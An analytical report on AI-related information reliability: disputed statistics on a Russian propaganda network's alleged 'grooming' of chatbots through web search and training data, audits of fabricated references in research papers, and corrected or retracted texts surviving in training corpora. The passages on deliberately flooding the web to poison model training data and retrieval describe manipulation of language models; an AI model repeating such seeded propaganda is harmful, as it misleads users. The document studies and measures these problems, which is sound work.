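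Both percentages come from fewer independent cases than their denominators suggest. Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots, which gave 52 pairings of question and chatbot. They ran each pairing eight times, but for three of the four chatbots the repeated answers nearly always agreed. All 34 Pravda citations come from five pairings, four of them involving Copilot, so replacing two or three questions could have changed the 8% noticeably. NewsGuard's 450 answers cover only 15 of the 207 claims it attributes to the network, and it does not explain how it chose them. The chatbots in both studies are now old, so neither percentage describes current products.

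NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells FAILSafe, a product that supplies AI developers with data on false claims and the sites that spread them. Alyukov and colleagues declare no funding for their study and no competing interests, so a sales motive is unlikely, though they could still be wrong.

Their criticism of NewsGuard is partly unfair. They write that its audit "relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters". By NewsGuard's account, that describes only some of the malign prompts, which make up a third of the total. They also object that NewsGuard mixed repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, so the objection could apply only to answers that repeat a claim and merely advise caution. They rightly complain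 that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts.

### Grooming or data voids

A data void is a subject that few reliable pages cover, so a search for it returns whatever somebody has published. Alyukov and colleagues offer data voids as an alternative to the grooming explanation.

The case for grooming starts with motive, since it is hard to see why anyone would publish thousands of articles a day on sites with so few readers unless the articles were partly meant for machines. NewsGuard adds that, according to VIGINUM, the network deliberately uses techniques to raise its pages in search results. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a round table there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard does not say that he runs the network, so his remark is better evidence that people were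 discussing the idea than that it explains these sites.

The strategy also appears to work, since seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested cited Pravda articles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* reports that Wikipedia articles have also cited the network's material, which would give it another way into models.

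The data-void explanation does not assume that anyone is targeting language models. A chatbot with web search depends on what the search finds. Many reliable pages address whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, but a Pravda page may be one of the few that mention the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Copilot cited Pravda in four of its eight answers about the laboratories. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and so does not seem to be aiming at gaps. Before the Pravda audit, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had blamed voids in a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

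According to Alyukov and colleagues, successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, whereas data voids should produce them mainly for obscure ones. All 34 citations came from the ten narrow questions and none from the three broad ones, and the researchers report a statistically significant association between specific prompts and citations.

The evidence is weaker than that sounds. Only five of the 13 questions drew any citations. Most of the 13 were narrow, so five picked at random would all have been narrow about one time in five. The paper also misdescribes part of its result. It attributes 20 of the citations to questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, but the appendix lists 12 from questions about Armenia, eight from one about NATO facilities in Odesa, and none from the question about laboratories in Ukraine.

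The prediction itself has a deeper problem, because flooding the web may work only where there is little competition, and then grooming would also produce citations only on obscure subjects. Sadeghi takes roughly this view. Her article appeared four months before the Harvard study, so it is not a reply, but it treats grooming as a way of exploiting data voids. Her example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor whom Russian state media invented and reported killed in January 2025. According to a military spokesperson, several employees of the Danish armed forces share the name but none is an F-16 instructor, so a search for the pilot would probably have found little except the false story. Inventing an event also creates a data void, because reliable outlets have nothing to report about it until one of them debunks the story.

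On that view the explanations are compatible, because the data void explains why a chatbot picks up the page and grooming may explain why somebody put it there. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids artificially, and say they cannot entirely rule out a campaign aimed at particular searches.

Their test also does not explain most of the false answers. Gemini confirmed false claims in seven of its 52 answers (13.5%) in each city. Those 14 answers make up two thirds of the 21 false answers in the study, but the appendix lists no citation of the Pravda network by Gemini. Gemini may have relied on other pages or on its training data, or it may have made the claims up. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because several chatbots went wrong on the same questions, but the citation counts cannot distinguish between the other two explanations.

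Other tests would better distinguish grooming from voids. If the network had groomed models through their training data, they should repeat its claims with web search switched off, and models trained after the flood should do so more often than earlier ones. If voids are the main cause, false answers should become rarer once a reliable page on the subject appears, and blocking Pravda alone should only lead chatbots to use other bad sources. Sadeghi reports something close to that last outcome. In May 2025, chatbots that no longer cited Pravda still repeated Russian narratives, now with links to other propaganda sites. She argues that this happened because these narratives had saturated the web, but a void would have the same effect.

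*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examined the training route directly by searching Common Crawl for the network's pages. It found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl holds about two billion items, and the pages must still pass developers' filters to be used in training.

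DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Having many pages in the archive therefore does not guarantee that a model will memorise a site's content.

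The method could not settle the question for Pravda, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab's statement that the 40,000 pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" is therefore a forecast. Recitation is also a limited test, because a model that can continue an article from its first sentence may still reject the article's claim when asked about it.

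### How "one third" travelled

The 33% figure has since appeared in research on training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. The model's developers filtered Russian-language text especially strictly, citing among their reasons an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives "in approximately one-third of responses".

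The number matches its source, so an ordinary quotation check might pass it, but the sentence leaves out the leading and malign prompts and the rule that counted hedged answers. The paper appeared five months after the Harvard study, but the passage does not mention that study's 5% figure. It also gives a figure of 3.6 million articles "in 2024 alone" and treats the Pravda network and Portal Kombat as the same thing.

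The filtering does not depend on these figures, because the developers also had to exclude some Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and they argue that Russian law suppresses dissent on the war, which makes Russian web text one-sided. It is unclear whether Russian text makes a model more receptive to propaganda. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four open models that shared a base model but were finetuned differently, testing them on ten contested wartime narratives in three languages. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and finetuning may work differently from pretraining, which is the stage TildeOpen's filter affects.

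Other retellings changed the claim itself. Deep in its report, NewsGuard correctly describes the 3.6 million as an annual estimate, but its opening paragraph calls them articles from 2024 that "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The audit had found chatbots citing 92 different articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project as the authority for the claim that the articles were reaching chatbots. In its own announcement, the nonprofit had claimed only a "likelihood" that such content was flooding training data.

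The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that developers' training data contain the material, but NewsGuard's audit did not test this. It also states that chatbots echoed narratives "including at least 207 provably false claims", although NewsGuard tested only 15 of them. Even Sadeghi, who helped write the audit, later summarised its result by saying that chatbots repeated the claims "as fact" one third of the time, which leaves out the hedged answers.

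A writer who wants to keep the figure can give its conditions in two sentences: "In early 2025 NewsGuard put 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network to ten chatbots, using innocent, leading and malign prompts. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, in some cases with a caveat." The figure should appear alongside the result from Alyukov and colleagues, who asked four chatbots only neutral questions in April 2025 and found that 5% of answers confirmed a false claim.

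## Checking the references of a survey article

A survey article can cite hundreds of papers, and few readers look any of them up. Suppose a survey on phishing cites "Harlow and Singh, *Phishing at Scale* (2024)", the invented reference from the table of failures. Checking it means separately verifying whether the paper exists, whether its authors, title, venue and year are right, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

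A reference can fail one check and pass the others. For example, it can list a real paper under the wrong authors, which fails only on details, or correctly list an irrelevant paper, which fails only on support. Software can do most of the checking for existence and details. Judging support requires reading the source, as in the tracing steps above, and probably deserves more of a checker's time. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8% of quotations in medicine contain a major error, whereas less than 1% of references in the audits below are invented.

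### An automated check, step by step

1. Parse the reference. The software splits it into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. It can read these fairly reliably from LaTeX source, the text file from which many authors produce their PDF. With only the PDF, it has to guess where each reference begins and ends.
2. Look up the identifier. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. The software should compare the paper it finds there with the reference, because a fabricated reference can carry a working link to some other paper.
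3. Match the title and authors against several databases, since none of them covers everything.
4. Search the web for whatever is left, such as reports, blog posts and software.
5. Send the doubtful references to a person, with the reason for each flag. That person looks for the paper itself, for instance in the contents of the journal issue or conference proceedings.

Title matching has to tolerate typing errors, so tools usually calculate a similarity score:

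similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

To compare two titles, the software counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. It divides that count by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1. A common cut-off is 0.9. Four wrong characters in a 60-character title give a score of 0.93, so the reference passes. If an author leaves a 30-character subtitle off an 80-character title, the score is about 0.63 and the software flags a real paper.

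A tool that compares only titles will also miss false authors. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched papers on computing education for fabricated references and confirmed 30. Seventeen of them combined a real title with at least some false authors. One gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a 2023 paper but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

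### Where a rate of 17% came from

The most alarming figure on citations in survey articles came from a faulty check. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) examined 50 surveys on large language models and generative AI, posted between September 2024 and January 2026. Software extracted 5,514 citations from the PDFs and searched for each one. It labelled 939 of them (17.0%) "phantoms" because the DOI was dead or no title in the databases was similar enough. İlter concluded that "nearly one in five citations leads nowhere".

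The paper's own breakdown undercuts that conclusion. It classifies 737 of the 939 phantoms as "syntax errors", which it describes as real papers whose details the PDF extraction garbled. Another 154 had dead DOIs, but at least 33 of these appear to be valid DOIs that the software cut short.

Software labeled only 48 citations as pure hallucinations, which is 0.87% of all citations and about one per survey. It applied the label whenever the closest title it found scored below 25% for similarity. The paper reports no manual search for these 48, so some may be real works that the databases do not list.

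The software could not classify another 1,780 citations, some because the extraction had run words together. İlter assumed that 30% of these were also phantoms, which raised the estimate to 26.7%, and called 17% a likely lower bound. In both steps, a failed search counted as evidence that a paper does not exist.

### What people confirmed by hand

The larger audits had people check the flags before publishing a count. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares titles and ran it on 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. When every search for a reference failed, a language model re-read the raw reference in case the parser had garbled it, and the search ran again. After the researchers removed text-recognition errors, 2,530 flags remained.

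Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references. They found that 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, 603 because the assistants could not trace them and 136 because they had wrong details. (The paper's table by conference adds up to 738.) The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

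Xu and colleagues also examined a random sample of 400 references that the tool had passed, and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, and 0.75% of 2.2 million is more than 16,000. They call their total a lower bound, and the tool's failure to compare authors supports that.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language processing. They checked only references that mentioned ACL venues or arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers. They then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first reference they judged false in each, and found at least one in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences,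 3.7% of papers had at least one such reference.

The fourth audit, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026), analysed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The data came from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools. It had scanned 4,841 papers, and its own staff had verified the flags. Ansari classified 66 references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The most obvious fault in the other seven was a valid identifier for a different paper (four cases), an unfilled template such as "Firstname Lastname" (two) or a merely plausible title (one).

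Ansari presents as a critical finding that all 100 references failed in more than one way, but the coding procedure guaranteed this result by assigning each reference both a primary and a secondary category. One person did all the coding, and the sample contains only references that GPTZero's tool had caught.

Denny and colleagues compared 113,588 references in 5,225 computing-education papers published since 2021 with the records of the ACM, a computing society that publishes many of the field's papers. They searched by hand for each of the 464 references that remained suspicious, and counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained provably false information. They found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026.

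| Audit | References examined | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denny and colleagues | 113,588 | 464 references | 30 fabricated | 6.5% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 741,656 extracted; only some eligible for flagging | 2,950 papers | 295 papers with a false reference | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million | 2,530 references | 603 untraceable, 136 with wrong details | 29% |

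Most of each tool's flags were false alarms. The last column is not a ranking of the tools, since the teams filtered their flags and defined a bad reference differently.

### Why a flag should not trigger a rejection

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct. For the computing-education study it is 30/464, or about 6.5%, so rejecting every flagged reference would have meant rejecting 434 that nobody had shown to be fabricated.

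The 6.5% precision overstates how well the software performed alone, because people had already sorted some of its flags. An automatic comparison of author names produced 1,278 flags, which Denny and colleagues cut to 225 by hand. A database search failed to find the titles of another 239 references. Without the manual sorting, there would have been 1,517 flags and a precision of about 2%.

Many of the false alarms came from the database rather than the papers. In 229 of the 828 cases that two coders examined in detail, the PDF had the correct reference and the ACM's record was wrong. For example, the software had turned the name "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar". Committee reports also caused problems because authors cite them in many different formats.

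Better software would be of limited help because fabricated references are so rare. A tool that caught all 30 fabrications among the 113,588 references and wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound ones would raise about 1,136 false alarms, and only 2.6% of the references it flagged would be fabricated. If such errors occurred independently, the tool would flag at least one sound reference in a third of papers with 40 references and in two thirds of surveys with 110, the average in İlter's sample. Rejecting every flagged document would therefore exclude most of the honest surveys.

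Several flags in one document are stronger evidence of a false reference than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference in only 5% of papers with one flag (123 of 2,256), but in 77% of those with four or more (59 of 77). The number of flags is therefore a sensible way to decide which papers to check first. However, an automatic cut-off at four flags would have rejected 18 papers without a confirmed false reference and missed 236 of the 295 that had one.

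Using a language model to check the references does not solve the problem either. The Decoder reports, in an article on the reference-checking tool CiteAudit, that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of legitimate citations as hallucinated. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the average accuracy was 38%, worse than chance. ERNIE-4.5 caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. All these models are now old, and the researchers note that their search settings may not have activated the models' full tools, so current systems may do better.

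Some publishers give authors a chance to correct questionable references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, a Taylor & Francis spokesperson said that the company returns articles with such references to the author. It usually rejects an article if they make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously affect the manuscript's integrity. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

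### How a false reference spreads

Language models can produce many false references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science, and between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model. The most recent references were the least reliable, with 99% of those dated 2025 invalid, compared with 28% of those dated 2000. Most authors don't ask a model for 30 references at once, so these rates don't predict how often a false one reaches a manuscript.

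Once a false reference appears in a paper, other authors may copy it. Google Scholar has entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. An author searching the topic may find such an entry, click "Cite" and paste the result into a new paper. The entry then has one more citation, which makes it look better established. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them.

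Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on tricking language models, supposedly published at ACL 2024. At least two real papers cite it. A tool that accepts a Google Scholar entry as proof would pass this reference, so a human checker should find the document itself.

People also spread false details without AI. Sixteen papers in the *GHOSTCITE* audit gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a real paper from 2020. The researchers traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews.

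A false reference is poor evidence that AI wrote the text around it. One 2022 security paper, presented before ChatGPT was released, cites an article that does not appear in the listed 2021 conference volume. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues suspect AI tools but say their data do not establish the cause. Several fabricated references in one paper, such as the 13 in a single NeurIPS paper, are stronger evidence that a model was used, though it may have supplied only the reference list.

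A fabricated reference in one NeurIPS paper may have come from a language model's training data. The reference, to a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in the first version of another team's preprint, and that team later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors. But those authors could also have copied it directly from the preprint, and the matching text is consistent with both explanations.

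### Mass-produced surveys and arXiv's rule

A survey can have an accurate reference list and still be useless. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, argue that AI-written surveys are making good ones harder to find. They compare this to a DDoS attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic, because researchers must sort through dozens of near-identical overviews. They complain that many of these surveys copy an existing way of dividing up the field, miss influential papers and offer little criticism of the work they describe.

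The main evidence is a set of 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy" in the title. The number of papers rose every year, and faster from about 2022. So did the average score from a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators also grew. In one month of 2025, at least five reviews appeared on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.

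These trends fit the argument, but none of them shows which surveys a model wrote. Submissions to arXiv were growing in every field, and the numbers of surveys and unusually prolific authors were rising before ChatGPT. According to the paper, a high detector score can mean that AI generated a text or only assisted with it, so a survey whose author used a model to correct the English could also score highly.

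The comparison of reference lists is weaker evidence. Lin and colleagues took ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs shared an average of about 60% to 70% of their references. They consider this higher than expected for independent authors, though they call it an indicator rather than proof. They did not compare it with the overlap among earlier surveys, and good surveys of a narrow topic should cite many of the same papers.

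The survey also almost certainly presents one result from a detection company's study as two. It reports that the study found a 72% increase in arXiv papers that may have involved AI, and "moreover" that the share with high AI scores "roughly doubled", from 3.6% to 6.2%. A rise from 3.6% to 6.2% is an increase of 72%.

İlter's audit covers only part of the complaint. All 50 surveys it checked come from the period that worries Lin and colleagues, and even the software's own count put pure hallucinations at under 1% of citations. This suggests that fabricated references are not the main problem with these surveys, but the audit did not measure whether they repeat each other or leave out important work.

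arXiv has since restricted such papers. In *Attention Authors* (2025), dated 31 October, it announced that its computer science category would take review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. Previously moderators could admit them at their discretion, according to HKUST Library, which quotes arXiv's explanation that language models have made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". Authors must now show proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject a submission without it.

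The rule does not affect papers reporting new research, although some early coverage suggested it was broader. 404 Media corrected an article that had implied that arXiv no longer accepted any computer science papers still under peer review. Denny and colleagues mention a separate arXiv proposal to impose long bans on authors who submit fabricated references.

The rule gives someone choosing surveys as training or reference material little assurance about their references. It doesn't cover surveys posted before the change, and peer reviewers rarely check reference lists. The 53 NeurIPS papers had all passed review. Of the 30 reviewers who answered the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one.

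## Finding claims that have been corrected or withdrawn

A citation can be real, accurate and relevant, and still lead to a paper that the journal has withdrawn. The official text of a law or technical standard can contain an error that its publisher corrected years ago. People who repeated a claim often never hear of the correction, or they ignore it, as most outlets did after MIT Sloan withdrew the ransomware paper.

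Publishers have different names for correction and withdrawal notices. In EU law, a corrigendum formally corrects an error in one or more language versions of a legal act, according to Biel and Pytel (2020). An erratum corrects a specific mistake, and the term is usual for RFCs, the numbered documents that define Internet standards. A retraction withdraws a whole journal article, for reasons ranging from honest error to fraud.

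### Why a copy lacks its correction

These notices normally leave the original publication unchanged. According to the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs*, RFCs do not change after publication, and their text, PDF and XML files do not include the errata. The EU publishes a corrigendum as a separate item in the Official Journal. Many journals also publish a retraction notice as a separate article, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), while authors' own copies remain scattered across preprint servers and other sites. A crawler that collects the original therefore collects the mistake without the correction, which enters the corpus only if somebody adds it.

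Corrections can also come very late. A notice in the Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (November 2023) concerns an obvious error in the Slovak version of a 2002 directive on the size and weight of road vehicles.

In English, Article 9(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002), on working time in road transport, requires employers to keep records of working hours for "at least two years". The French text, *Directive 2002/15/CE* (2002), first said "au moins un an" (at least one year). Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, lists this among the errors that the EU has since corrected, but a copy on a French Senate website has the original wording. A model trained on such a copy could lead a haulage company to keep its records for half the required time.

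Comparing the two languages reveals that one of them must be wrong. Only the corrigendum settles which.

### Looking up a document

1. Find the document's identifier, such as an article's DOI, an RFC number or the CELEX number that identifies an EU legal document. Note the language and date of the copy.
2. Look up the identifier in the correction register for that field.
3. Compare the notice with the copy. The correction may concern one word in one language, and the copy may already include it.
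4. Drop the document, replace the faulty text or add a label that states what changed and when.
5. Record the date of the lookup, and repeat it before each new release of the dataset.

| Field | Register | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, which has corrigenda and consolidated texts | A correction may affect only one language |
| Internet standards | The RFC Editor's errata pages | Anyone can find reported errata there that nobody has verified |
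| Journal articles | Crossref, which includes the Retraction Watch database | The lists are incomplete, and journals label their notices inconsistently |

For EU law, the easiest replacement is usually the consolidated text, which combines an act with its later amendments and corrections. According to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, this text has no legal effect, so a lawyer would still cite the act and the corrigendum. Not finding an act in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated texts* is no reason to discard it, because acts that have never been amended or corrected have no consolidated text.

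For RFCs, a builder should apply only errata with the status "Verified", but should not assume that a "Rejected" report is wrong. Under the rules of the IESG (2021), the group that manages the Internet's standards process, reviewers reject a report if it is invalid or if it proposes a change so large that it needs a new RFC.

For journal articles, a builder can download the Retraction Watch database or query Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023) reports that Crossref then listed about 14,000 retractions and Retraction Watch 43,000, with about 50,000 between them. Publishers' own reports would therefore have missed more than two thirds of the known cases. Crossref has since combined the two in one service, and its *Retraction Watch* documentation says that a "source" field shows whether the publisher or Retraction Watch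 supplied the record. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that even his database is not comprehensive, so an article with no listed retraction may still have been retracted.

Whether to drop, replace or label a faulty passage depends on what the text is for. A builder who wants a model to state current law should replace the passage, whereas a legal historian may need the original with a label. Retracted papers have no corrected version to substitute, so dropping them is simplest. But some journals retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the findings in those papers may be sound. A label giving the reason for retraction distinguishes them from papers retracted for unreliable findings.

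Explainers and threat reports rarely have an entry in any of these registers. If the university group in the phishing example corrects its count, the notice will appear with the group's paper, not with the explainer that still gives the old figure, so a checker has to look up the primary sources the explainer cites. Removing a retracted paper from a corpus still leaves every text that relied on it.

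There may be many such texts. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a free index of research. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such late citation per paper, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations. Some of these citations may discuss the retraction. None of the 24 that Gracia could confirm did so, and 15 of them relied on the retracted paper's results, but this part of the study failed its own quality check.

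### Official errors in four training datasets

Gracia mainly wanted to find out how many of these errors remain in public training data. Before each step, he wrote down the method, a pass mark and a prediction. He timestamped the files in the Bitcoin blockchain so that others could verify that they existed by that time. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only his own logs show that he wrote the plan first.

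A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the reading, classifying and judging, and other sessions of the same model checked samples of its work. In a typical check, at least 27 of 30 randomly drawn cases had to be confirmed. Two sessions of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both could see Claude's classifications. The only outside human reviewer was a law student, who checked the legal examples, six model answers and three sentences of the discussion.

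Gracia, the sole author, co-founded Loxyn, which developed the measuring instrument and makes knowledge tools for businesses. The company stands to gain if people think the problem is serious. But he published the data, six failed controls and several incorrect predictions, which makes it easier to see where the results are weak.

| What Gracia searched for | Dataset | Found | Searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
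| Erroneous wording in EU acts | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 | 2,082 | 95.5% |
| Web copies of erroneous EU wording, French and Italian | FineWeb-2 | At least 124 | 1,764 | 7.0% |
| Web copies of erroneous RFC wording | A sample of FineWeb | At least 60 | 2,321 | 2.6% |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a corpus of research papers | About 12,200 | 38,422 | 32% |

The 95.5% is less surprising than it looks, because EurlexResources contains EU acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents in the files he checked, so the known errors should still be there. The percentage is of passages that the EU had already found to be wrong in one language version, not of EU law in general. It excludes 878 corrections for which the search could not distinguish the original wording from the corrected one. The search rule failed its first check, with 24 of 30 cases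 right. Gracia changed the rule, and the new version passed a check on 30 new cases.

Many of the errors are trivial. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. Of the 46, 21 come from acts still in force, including the road transport directive and the directive on the legal protection of databases. The Italian version of the database directive has "obtaining, verifying and presenting" where the correct text has "or". Read literally, it would require a database owner to prove investment in all three activities, when one is enough.

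Far fewer errors turned up on the ordinary web. Gracia's AI readers confirmed copies of 124 of the 1,764 erroneous EU passages, and a later check reduced the count to about 116. The rate was 11.0% for Italian and 2.4% for French. Most of the copies were outside EU websites, so a correction on EUR-Lex would not reach them. These counts are minimums because the readers opened at most five candidate pages for each correction. Gracia had predicted an overall circulation rate of at least 20%, but he could not measure that rate reliably and dropped it.

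Of 2,321 verified errata for Internet standards, 60 still had their erroneous wording in pages crawled more than a month after somebody reported the mistake. One of these errors gives an option number in DHCP, the system that assigns addresses to devices, as 51 instead of 53, which could mislead a programmer. When Gracia counted from each erratum's last update instead of the initial report, only two remained, mainly because many records had changed during a 2019 migration.

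The count of retracted papers is an estimate too. Software matched titles and years and found 12,651 apparent copies in peS2o. After the matching failed its first check, Gracia examined 150 new matches, of which 145 were right:

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

The 95% interval runs from 11,694 to 12,470. Nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers he searched for were in the corpus. For 115 of the 145 confirmed matches (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. A model trained on peS2o alone could not learn that most of these papers had been retracted, though a model also trained on other data might.

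### What five models answered

Gracia wrote 59 questions based on serious corrections. Each question has one answer in the original text and a different one in the corrected text. Five models answered the questions from memory. They ranged in size from Mistral 7B, which runs on a personal computer, to Qwen3 235B.

| Answer | Number | Share of all 295 answers | Share of the 127 that chose a version |
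|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous version | 57 | 19% | 45% |
| Corrected version | 70 | 24% | 55% |
| Neither version | 168 | 57% | Not counted |

The abstract's 45% is the error rate among answers that committed to one of the two versions. Across all answers to the 59 questions, the models gave the erroneous version 19% of the time. An explainer that reported "models give the outdated rule in 45% of answers" would therefore overstate the rate by more than a factor of two. The 19% doesn't measure overall accuracy either, because the 168 answers that committed to neither version may have been vague or wrong in some other way, and only one was an admission that the model did not know.

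The 45% rate is imprecise because the test had only 59 questions. The interval, adjusted for five models answering the same questions, is 31% to 60%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between the two versions. The rate was 53% for questions about scope and 32% for the rest. The test had no control questions about passages that had never needed correction, so it does not show whether corrected passages are harder for models than other details of EU law.

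In a second test, the models were given both passages and had to choose the one that applies. For the road transport directive, the choice would be between "at least one year" and "at least two years". Each pair appeared in both orders. The models chose the corrected version in 53.4% of cases when given only the passages, and the share was the same when the prompt also named the act. It rose to 92.9% when each passage had a date and a label, either "original text" or "corrigendum".

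The order of the passages largely explains the result without labels. The correct passage is B in half of the prompts, so a model that always answers "B" scores 50%. Without labels, the four larger models answered "B" between 82% and 95% of the time and chose the same version in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs. With labels, they chose the same version in both orders for 235 pairs and were right 99% to 100% of the time, while Mistral 7B was right only 65% of the time.

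The labelled task was easy because the prompt explained that one version came from a corrigendum and the label showed which, but someone who supplies documents to a model can provide the same explanation and labels. Labels also helped when a model had earlier given the erroneous answer from memory, and it chose the corrected text in 91% of these cases. Gracia always added the date and the word "corrigendum" together, so it is unclear whether a date alone would be enough. He did not test the effect of including such labels in training text.

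Gracia tried to connect the errors to training data and found no link. He compared a legal model, trained on the collection that includes EurlexResources, with the general model its developers built it from. Both models fill in missing words and do not chat. Gracia measured which wording each model rated as more probable in 1,602 pairs, and predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that chance could explain. The study therefore shows that the datasets contain errors and that models sometimes repeat them, but not that the models learned them there.

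### Retracted papers in chatbot answers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini judge the quality of 217 widely discussed papers 30 times each. Every paper had been retracted or was in serious doubt for other reasons. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 papers received relatively high scores, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

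The model might have been able to identify some retractions but failed to mention them. Thelwall (2026) tested this possibility more directly in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* by giving three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asking whether each had been retracted. The models recognised between 12% and 18% as retracted, and often gave wrong reasons. They wrongly labelled ordinary papers as retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers. The models had evidently learned something about retractions, but far too little for users to rely on.

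Chatbots can be much more likely to wrongly flag a valid paper as retracted when its author is known for retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, of which 50 were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were valid papers by him and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts, which suggests that they judged papers partly by his reputation.

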